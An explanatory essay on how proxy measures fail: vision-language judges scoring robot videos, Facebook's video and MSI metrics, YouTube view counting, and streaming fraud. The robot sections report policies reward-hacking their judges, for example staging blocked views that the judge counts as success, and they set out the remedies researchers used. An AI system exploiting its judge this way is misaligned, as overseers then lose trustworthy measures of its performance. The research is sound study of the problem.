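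Tian and colleagues tried to improve a GPT-5 judge without retraining it by showing it examples of failure before it scored a new video. Written descriptions of failures helped little. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. The researchers tested the improved judge on recordings and did not train a policy against it. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so someone with a new task would first have to record failures of it.

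### The same video with different words

A judge's errors can also come from how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 real-robot videos from RoboReward's test collection and wrote an average of nine equivalent instructions for each. In their opening example, a judge gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

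When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, 61% of videos received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5) from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share was 30% with GPT-5.1, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with RoboReward 8B. The chance that any single rewording would reverse the original verdict was lower, at 26%, 10%, 5% and 4% respectively.

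Some of the apparent contradictions may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. Other language models had screened the instructions, and human annotators objected to one of a sample of 169 that passed. At that rate, about 5% of videos would have at least one faulty instruction. Such instructions could explain much of RoboReward 8B's 3% rate when only individual words changed, but not the high rates of the general-purpose models.

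The policy does not choose the instruction, so it cannot exploit these contradictions directly. But if an engineer uses the same wording throughout training, that wording could determine whether the judge rewards a particular failure. Average accuracy does not reveal this risk. Flash-Lite and Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error of 0.97 points, but when each picked the best of 20 attempts, Flash-Lite's choices averaged a true score of 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 from random choice, while Sonnet's averaged 3.98.

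Jeung and colleagues tested two remedies. Averaging the scores for several wordings reduced the contradictions but did not remove them, and it requires several queries per video. The other remedy trains the judge with a penalty when its scores for equivalent instructions differ:

loss = prediction error + λ × variance of the scores across wordings

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. For Qwen3-VL-4B, training with this loss cut the share of contradictory videos from 20% to 5.7% in the hardest condition. RoboReward 4B, which has the same base model but no such penalty, was at 8.6%, so much of this gain may come from training on robot videos. The researchers tested both remedies only on recorded videos and did not train a policy against either.

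### New robots, rooms and cameras

A judge that works well in one laboratory can also fail in another. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on videos from one laboratory and 1.37 on videos from another. Even RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, was off by 1.39 points on a two-armed robot in Tokyo. An engineer who relied on the overall average could choose a judge that works badly in their own laboratory.

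These gaps do not show how much a new room or camera worsens the model's judgments, because the laboratories also used different robots and tasks. A cleaner test would be to film the same attempts with two cameras and compare the verdicts, much as Jeung and colleagues changed the words while keeping the video fixed.

A judge trained on real videos may also do worse on simulated ones. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained policies on four simulated tasks with several judges. The policies trained with RoboReward never succeeded, although it had worked on the arm in Lee's laboratory. RoboReward had learned from videos of real robots, so the simulated images may have been too unfamiliar. Alternatively, the policies may have learned to collect its partial credit without completing the tasks.

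Training the judge on a wider range of material seems to help. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on videos of robots as well as millions of images and video frames for general reasoning about space and time. The judge could guide policies on types of robot and from camera angles that were absent from its training. When the researchers left out the general material, the judge became more sensitive to changes in viewpoint and scene texture, and policies trained against it exploited its mistakes more often.

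### Policies that learn to satisfy the judge

Gumbsch and colleagues asked an ordinary Qwen3-VL model whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and used its answers as the only reward for training the robot's policy. As training went on, the model rated more and more attempts as successful, but the robot never completed the task. The model tended to report success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Qwen3-VL had this weakness before training began, and the policy learned to produce the attempts that triggered it.

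Their remedy, Demo2Reward, makes use of the sensitivity to wording that Jeung and colleagues measured. It searches for an instruction that produces fewer false positives:

1. A person or an existing controller provides a few successful demonstrations, with labels that mark when the task is complete.
2. The software cuts each demonstration at every possible point, which yields many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones.
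3. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
4. The software keeps the new instruction if it improves the score, and repeats the process 100 times.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. On a can-moving task, the judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all finished ones with the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones.

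Because the weight is so small, an instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.00, and a perfect one only 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it has found such an instruction, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Some of the instructions they found were odd, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model classified it as red when it was beside the gripper.

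The researchers then trained policies against the new instructions. In simulation, success rates were up to 40% higher than with the original wording. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 attempts, and similar to that of a policy rewarded by a hand-written success criterion. Rejecting almost a third of genuine successes did little harm here, probably because the policies also learned from demonstrations.

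Demo2Reward tunes the judge only on unfinished versions of good attempts. These do not include tricks a policy might invent, such as hiding the object behind the gripper, so the policy training is more convincing evidence that the judge is reliable than the absence of false positives in the clips. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

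Schroeder and colleagues gave their judge, SOLE-R1, a harder task, because their policies began with random movements and had no demonstrations or other reward. SOLE-R1 is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that describes what has changed at each step of the video and then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers tested it on 40 tasks, most in four simulators and six on a real arm in a laboratory, where they ran each experiment only once.

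Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the judge reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The researchers also compared the progress each judge reported with the robot's actual progress. When the policies they trained failed, GPT-5 and Gemini had often reported high progress, which is a sign of reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 had usually reported low progress. The researchers then reviewed 100 recorded attempts and sorted the failures by their main cause.

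| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Judge relied on appearances, such as a hand near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Judge missed a brief event, such as a first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Judge could not tell the state of an object | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general-purpose models sometimes classified a blocked view as a lifted object, and policies learned to arrange such views, much as the gripper had in 2017. SOLE-R1 instead missed real progress, so often on some tasks that the policy, which had no demonstrations or exploration bonus, had nothing to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and their successors may be harder to exploit.

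GPT-5 ranked third of the 22 models in RoboReward's test. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate judges generally produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and they consider progress on the test a meaningful sign of practical usefulness. But the test uses average error, which counts a score that is too high the same as one that is too low, and its recorded videos cannot include the tricks that a future policy will discover.

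SOLE-R1 also provides the best evidence that training on failures makes a judge harder to exploit. For simulated videos, the researchers inserted random actions into good demonstrations so that the robot actually failed. They then trained another version of the judge without these failures, using only good demonstrations and copies with some segments played in reverse. Policies trained against this version exploited it substantially more often. The finding supports Tian and colleagues' argument and suggests that a judge learns something from failures in real physical interaction that it does not learn from edited successes. However, the simulated failures came from random actions, and a deployed robot may fail in other ways.

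Schroeder and colleagues caution that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors, and that a physical robot needs separate monitoring. In a simulator, software can compare the model's judgment with the true state of the objects. On a robot in a home or factory, people would have to check a sample of attempts. A small sample can be enough when the exploit is severe. In the nut-fitting experiment, every attempt the model approved was a failure, so watching five approved attempts would have revealed the problem.

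Such checks would also produce the recordings that judges lack. Tian and colleagues ask companies that operate robot fleets to label and release recordings of failures from routine work instead of discarding them.

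## Views and plays on Facebook, YouTube and Deezer

Online platforms count views and plays with much simpler detectors than the vision-language models used to evaluate robots. Their software records when a video or song starts and stops, and a logging rule determines how long it must play to count. The counts can still be misleading. Facebook made an arithmetic error, YouTube creators responded to how the site ranked videos, and outsiders who earn money from each play on music streaming services have used software to imitate listeners.

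### Facebook's faulty average

In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated how long people watched videos. Its "average duration of video viewed" was supposed to be the total viewing time divided by the number of people who had played the video. According to a Facebook notice quoted in Social Media Today, the company had instead divided the total by the number who watched for at least three seconds. The mistake lasted two years (Toh, *Why Facebook's Ad Buyers Are Not Happy Right Now*, 2016).

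In *The Facebook Video Metric Mess*, Staros gives the example of a video that plays 100 times as people scroll through their feeds. In 90 of these plays, people leave after a second or two, for a total of 180 seconds. The other 10 plays total 250 seconds. By the stated definition, the average is 430 / 100 = 4.3 seconds. Facebook's calculation would have given 430 / 10 = 43 seconds, because it left out the 90 short plays but kept their viewing time.

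This was a detector error, since it arose under ordinary conditions and nobody was gaming the number. Its size depended on how many people left early:

faulty average / correct average = all plays / plays of at least three seconds

Facebook told the advertising agency Publicis Media that it had probably overstated the average by 60% to 80%. By this formula, an overstatement of that size would mean that between 56% and 63% of plays lasted at least three seconds.

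The faulty numbers could rank videos in the wrong order, because the mistake was larger for videos that more people abandoned immediately. This weakens Social Media Today's argument that advertisers could still have used the numbers to compare videos because the same mistake affected them all. In the table, video A is Staros's example and video B is an invented one that keeps half of its viewers.

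| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Short plays | 90, totalling 180 seconds | 50, totalling 100 seconds |
| Long plays | 10, totalling 250 seconds | 50, totalling 1,000 seconds |
| Correct average | 4.3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Facebook's faulty average | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Average of long plays only | 25 seconds | 20 seconds |

The average play of video B lasts more than twice as long as that of video A, but Facebook would have reported an average for B about half as long as A's. People who left quickly even raised the faulty average. If another 90 people scrolled past video A after two seconds each, its faulty average would rise from 43 to 61 seconds, while its correct average would fall to 3.2 seconds.

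The last row follows from an argument by Andrew Montalenti of the analytics company Parse.ly, who told TechCrunch that plays under three seconds are accidental and shouldn't count. Leaving out both the short plays and their viewing time gives 25 seconds for video A. Staros considers this the right figure for advertisers who pay only for three-second views. These advertisers would also need to know the share of plays that reached three seconds, because the figure excludes the 90% of the audience who left almost immediately.

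Facebook said the mistake had not affected billing. Advertisers who sued argued that the inflated averages had still cost them money by making video ads seem more valuable and so raising their price, according to MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics*. They alleged that the true overstatement was 150% to 900%, which would mean that only 10% to 40% of plays had lasted at least three seconds.

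In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle the suit, which it still called "without merit" (Fortune, 2019). The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in June 2020. It covered more than a million US advertisers who had paid for video ads between February 2015 and September 2016. Lawyers received $12 million in fees, which left less than $28 per advertiser on average. Because the case was settled, no court determined how large the overstatement was or whether it had raised prices.

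Facebook could correct this error without new data because it already had the total time and the number of plays. An outside firm with access to both could have found the mistake by repeating the division, and Publicis called for such independent verification. By December 2016 Facebook had disclosed several more errors, including page-reach totals that were up to 55% too high. It had also announced a Measurement Council and closer work with outside measurement firms, according to *Here’s Why Facebook’s Repeated Measurement Mistakes Matter* (Ingram, 2016).

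### YouTube's change from views to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube designed its video suggestions and search results to produce views. As YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, an August 2012 blog post, this rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos people went on to watch.

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (YouTube, 2021), Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the system, gives the example of a tennis fan who searches for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that seems from its title and thumbnail to contain them, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and the searcher has to click through several such videos to reach the match itself.

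Suppose the searcher leaves three of these videos after 10 seconds each and then watches 20 minutes of highlights. Each of the four videos gains one view, whereas a ranking that led straight to the highlights would have produced only one view in total. The view counter works correctly, so the problem is a definition gap, which creators widened with misleading titles and thumbnails. Watch time gives the highlights 120 times as much credit as each of the other videos.

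YouTube began using watch time for suggested videos in March 2012 and extended it to search that October. According to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted this loss and reported that watch time had risen at once.

The news site Softpedia gave a less favourable account, reporting that the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 minutes but that total time on the site had fallen. If views fall by 20%, the average view must be 25% longer to keep total viewing time the same, and Softpedia's figures show a rise of only 17%. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, though, because the figures may cover different periods and time on the site can also include browsing.

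Some creators soon responded to the new measure by shortening their videos to increase the share that people watched, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic was sure to work, because it was ranking videos by how much they added to a whole viewing session, including the videos watched next. This made it harder for creators to manipulate the target by changing a video's length, but it still gave YouTube a reason to prolong sessions whether or not people were glad of it afterwards.

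In 2012 YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Goodrow is more cautious in his article, where he describes staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking, and concludes that "not all watchtime is equal".

### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

YouTube therefore began to survey viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars. Most views produce no survey answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict what every viewer would have answered. YouTube tests the predictions against some real answers that it kept out of the training data.

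This held-out check can show whether the model predicts the answers of people who respond to the surveys, but it provides no direct evidence about people who don't. If 80% of respondents liked a video but only 60% of the others did, a model that predicted 80% for everyone would pass. YouTube could look for such a difference by persuading a random sample of people who usually ignore the surveys to answer one.

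*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* discusses the same difficulty for another video recommender. The 2026 paper reports that questionnaire answers correlate strongly with viewers' behaviour, but that behaviour alone cannot easily establish the absolute level of satisfaction. The correlations for the lice cameras had the same limitation. The paper also describes questionnaire answers as extremely sparse, which makes it hard to train a model on them.

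The questionnaires in that paper measure people's immediate experience of the current video. Such a survey could miss the regret Goodrow describes, because someone might enjoy each of ten videos and still wish the next morning that they had gone to bed.

Satisfaction can also conflict with YouTube's other aims. Goodrow points out that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it. For such cases, human evaluators assess a sample of videos, and YouTube trains classifiers on their judgments. YouTube then demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, regardless of their watch time or ratings.

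After YouTube introduced this policy in 2019, US viewers spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. If YouTube uses the same classifiers to choose which videos to demote and to measure the result, this figure could overstate the drop, because borderline videos that the classifiers miss would be neither demoted nor counted. Fresh evaluations of a random sample of recommended videos would avoid this problem.

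When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them unrestricted. The earlier ranking had apparently favoured videos that reduced viewing in the longer run, so it was not maximising even its own measure.

### A view from the first frame

While YouTube was moving its recommendations away from views, it made the public view count easier to increase. Since 31 March 2025, it has counted a view whenever a Short, one of its brief vertical videos, starts to play or replay. Tubefilter (2025) reported that people previously had to watch for a few seconds, and that the change matched how Instagram and TikTok count views. According to Social Media Today, YouTube had kept the old threshold vague to discourage people from gaming the count.

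Shorts play automatically as people swipe through a feed, so the new count partly measures how often YouTube puts a video in front of someone. If the 100 plays of video A had been plays of a Short, it would now have 100 views, compared with 10 under a three-second threshold. Counting replays also favours very short clips. Someone who spends a minute watching a ten-second Short six times adds six views, compared with one for watching a one-minute Short.

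YouTube kept the stricter count under the name "engaged views" and told creators that their share of advertising revenue and their eligibility for its partner programme would still depend on it. Creators can see engaged views in their analytics and use them to compare their Shorts. Public views from people who swipe past a Short therefore earn its creator nothing extra from YouTube, though a sponsor who looks only at the public count might pay too much.

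On 24 August 2026, YouTube extended the new rule to all its formats. A video now gains a view if someone hovers over its thumbnail and it starts to play. It gains an engaged view if the person clicks on it or keeps watching past the first few seconds. YouTube (2026) said that its recommendations would not change and that most of its analytics, including average view duration, would continue to use engaged views. That average would be inflated, as Facebook's was, if the viewing time included plays too short to count as engaged views.

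YouTube uses a third count for advertisers. When an ad runs among the Shorts, the public count rises as soon as the ad starts, but the advertiser pays only if someone clicks on it or watches for at least 10 seconds, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*. Keeping separate counts lets YouTube loosen the public number without changing what it pays creators or charges advertisers. But the audience sees only the looser number, as Search Engine Journal points out in *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*. Someone choosing between two videos can no longer tell how many of the views came from people who scrolled past.

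Neither definition guarantees that a person was watching. YouTube says it checks that views come from humans and discards suspicious ones, such as those from someone playing the same video in several browser tabs.

### Michael Smith's fake listeners

Music streaming services have a stronger reason to look for fake plays because they pay musicians for each play. A service typically divides a percentage of its revenue among musicians in proportion to their plays. Suppose it has $1,000 to distribute and people play songs 100,000 times, so each play earns one cent. If someone uses bots to add 25,000 plays, each play earns only 0.8 cents, and the owner of the bots collects $200 that would otherwise have gone to the other musicians.

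Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this from 2017 to 2024 on services including Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music. The indictment, US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how the scheme worked:

1. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open thousands of accounts with them under false names.
2. He ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, where software played his songs continuously.
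3. He collected the royalties and used part of them to pay for the accounts' subscriptions.

In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs, could produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. The bots fed false input to a counter that was working normally, as do the machines that swing a phone to add steps.

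The services looked for songs with suspiciously many plays, so Smith needed to spread his plays over more songs. With 100 songs, each would have had about 6,600 plays a day, but with 100,000, each would have had fewer than seven. In December 2018 he told two partners that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud policies. By then he had begun working with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of generated tracks. Smith made up titles and artist names for them, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calm Baseball".

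Spreading the plays over more songs made each song look normal, but an account that plays 636 songs a day still has to run almost around the clock. At Smith's rate, it would earn about $95 a month. If he had limited each account to 60 songs a day, like a keen listener, it would have earned only $9 a month before the cost of its subscription. A filter that examines accounts as well as songs could therefore remove most of the profit without identifying every bot.

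A distributor warned Smith in March 2018 about signs of streaming abuse and planned that October to remove his music. A streaming service concluded in March 2019 that he had committed fraud, and the organisation that collects certain royalties for US songwriters halted his payments in 2023. Smith denied the accusations each time and continued through other distributors. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

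The indictment alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He agreed to give up about $8 million.

Cooke reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) that prosecutors had sought nearly four years. Smith's lawyers argued that he had not really affected other artists. This is hard to accept because the services pay artists from a shared pool, although the loss to any one artist may have been too small to notice.

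### Two filters at Deezer

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has published the most detailed figures on generated music. Its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that it now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Smith's method helps explain the contrast, because hiding fake plays requires many tracks with few plays each.

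Deezer uses separate detectors for generated music and fake plays. The music detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that AI models leave in the audio. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones.

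Those error rates may not apply to every AI music generator. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) about a report in which his team acknowledged that the detector recognises songs only from certain generators, so people can get around it. Deezer has since reported significant progress in detecting songs from generators that were not in its training data. But fraudsters have a reason to look for generators the detector still misses, and Deezer's count of AI music would not include tracks from those generators.

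To measure how many generated tracks its detector misses, Deezer needs test tracks whose origin it already knows, including some from new generators. Checking a sample by ear would not reveal the missed tracks. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell generated songs from a human one.

Deezer's announcements do not explain how it recognises fake plays, but they do set out what happens to the tracks and the plays:

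| What Deezer detects | Recommendations | Royalties |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated track | Excludes the track from automated recommendations and editorial playlists | Still pays for genuine plays |
| Fake play of any track | No separate rule announced | Excludes the play |

Because the two detectors use different evidence, a generated track that the first one misses can still lose its royalties if the second flags its plays as fake. The second detector is also needed for fraud that involves no AI music. Across Deezer's catalogue, 8% of plays were fraudulent in 2025. If generated tracks had at most 3% of plays that year and 85% of those were fake, their fake plays made up at most 2.6% of all plays, or about a third of the fraud, and the rest of the fraud involved other music.

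Deezer's recommendation policy affects the 85% figure, so the figure does not measure how many people would choose to hear generated music. Suppose 85 of every 100 plays of AI tracks are fake and 15 are genuine. If recommending those tracks tripled the genuine plays to 45, the fraudulent share would fall to about 65% with the same number of fake plays. The figure also depends on the fraud detector, since any fake play it misses counts as genuine.

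Excluding fake plays removes the reward for fraud on Deezer, but it has not stopped people from uploading generated tracks. Deezer received about 30,000 of them a day in September 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Distributors can send the same track to many services, so uploading it may be worthwhile even if only one of them pays for fake plays. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would start deleting generated tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months.

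## Comments, reshares and thumbs-up at Facebook and in ChatGPT

YouTube moved from views to watch time because a click is weak evidence that someone wanted to see a video. For a similar reason, Facebook began in 2018 to rank posts by how much interaction between people they were likely to produce. In 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to help train its model. Software records comments, reshares and button presses almost without error, so miscounting explains little of what went wrong. At both Facebook and OpenAI, the counts were a poor measure of what the company wanted, and people or models adapted to them.

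### How Facebook scored an interaction

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the site's main list of posts, would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in internal documents that the change was also meant to reverse the decline.

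Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the points Facebook assigned in the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, and a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

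Facebook ordered the News Feed to produce as many of these points as it could. To rank a post before a viewer has responded to it, the software has to predict the response. In simplified form:

expected points = Σ (points for a response × closeness × predicted chance of that response)

The table applies the formula to two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people, and leaves out the closeness multiplier.

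| Response | Points each | Friend's photo of a new puppy | Article attacking a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 150 likes, 150 points | 40 likes, 40 points |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 20 "love", 100 points | 40 "angry", 200 points |
| Reshare without text | 5 | None | 10 reshares, 50 points |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 comments, 150 points | 25 comments, 750 points |
| Total | | 175 responses, 400 points | 115 responses, 1,040 points |

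The article gets fewer responses than the puppy post but 2.6 times as many points, mostly from its comments. If all the people arguing under it were strangers, the multiplier of 0.3 would cut its score to 312 and the puppy post would rank higher. If they belonged to the same group, the article would score 520 and still rank higher.

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). "You are a complete idiot" would qualify and "Congratulations!" would not. This is a definition gap, because the software could apply the rule correctly and still give 30 points to an insult.

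Before choosing the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The company also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than others, to predict how many original posts people would write later. The points therefore reflected partly what people found meaningful and partly what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys appeared not to ask about the content of posts or comments, which distinguishes an insult from a kind word.

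### How publishers and political parties responded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list of remarks that, according to BuzzFeed, nearly all white people make. Readers shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, so he had a reason to complain, but Facebook's own analysis supported him. In November 2018 a researcher there found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. Topics that anger people might attract both clicks and negative comments, so the correlation does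 not show that the comments caused the clicks.

Political parties also changed what they posted. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, a shift the team attributed to the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

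The parties' adaptation is policy influence, because the ranking changed which posts people wrote. Even users who ignored political arguments could therefore have more hostile posts to choose from. Most of the evidence comes from the parties themselves, which have an interest in blaming Facebook for their negative campaigning. Outside data are hard to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding by the firm Constella Intelligence that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of the rise.

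Facebook could have separated the two causes by ranking posts from before 2018 with both the old and the new points. Any increase in hostile posts at the top would come from the points alone, because nobody wrote the old posts with MSI in mind. A further increase in later posts would suggest that authors had adapted, unless political events explained it.

The change helped with the problem that had worried Facebook. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes an internal note that recorded an increase in time spent looking at the News Feed. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, such as long videos. By early 2019, however, the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped to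 increase visits. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users had also said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

### The weights that Facebook cut

A Facebook employee asked early on whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

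Facebook lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook had planned other changes for the same date, including new weights for other reactions and a filter for deleted and single-character comments, so the change to "angry" may not account for all of the improvement.

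In the invented example, cutting the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points lowers the article's score from 1,040 to 900, and cutting it to zero lowers the score to 840. Even then, the article scores more than twice as high as the puppy, because the angry comments still count for 30 points each. Removing one bad proxy is easy and can help, but it leaves the rest of the definition gap.

As another remedy, Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful. That was enough to push most of these posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

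Facebook's data scientists also studied "downstream MSI", which favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it for political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

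Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. His point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the ranking gave parties a reason to post more attacks. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. ABC News (2021) reported that Zuckerberg defended the change as one that showed people fewer viral videos and more from their friends and family, even though he knew they would spend less time on the site. In 2021 Facebook began to put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such topics outweighed the benefits.

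### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's documents cannot show whether users wanted the posts they responded to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this question on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

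The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each outcome varied among the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
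| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet survey participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more overall than those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. This is good evidence of a definition gap, although people may also understate their taste for angry tweets in a survey.

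The audit cannot measure policy influence because it took place at a single time. Twitter's users may already have learned to write what the ranking favoured, and the ranking may have influenced whom they followed. Both effects would change the most recent tweets too, so the comparison could understate the ranking's full effect.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But they were less partisan almost entirely because tweets by the other political side had been removed, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed became much less hostile without excluding the other side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of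 which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

### Six months with a different ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest field test of alternatives, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of five rankings. One ranking moved posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and down for insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings, bringing news to as much as 15% of the feed. Language models or similar classifiers judged the posts.

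On average, the five rankings reduced the difference between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States, this difference has grown by about 0.6 points a year. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. Moving away from a platform's own ranking therefore does not always reduce the time people spend on it.

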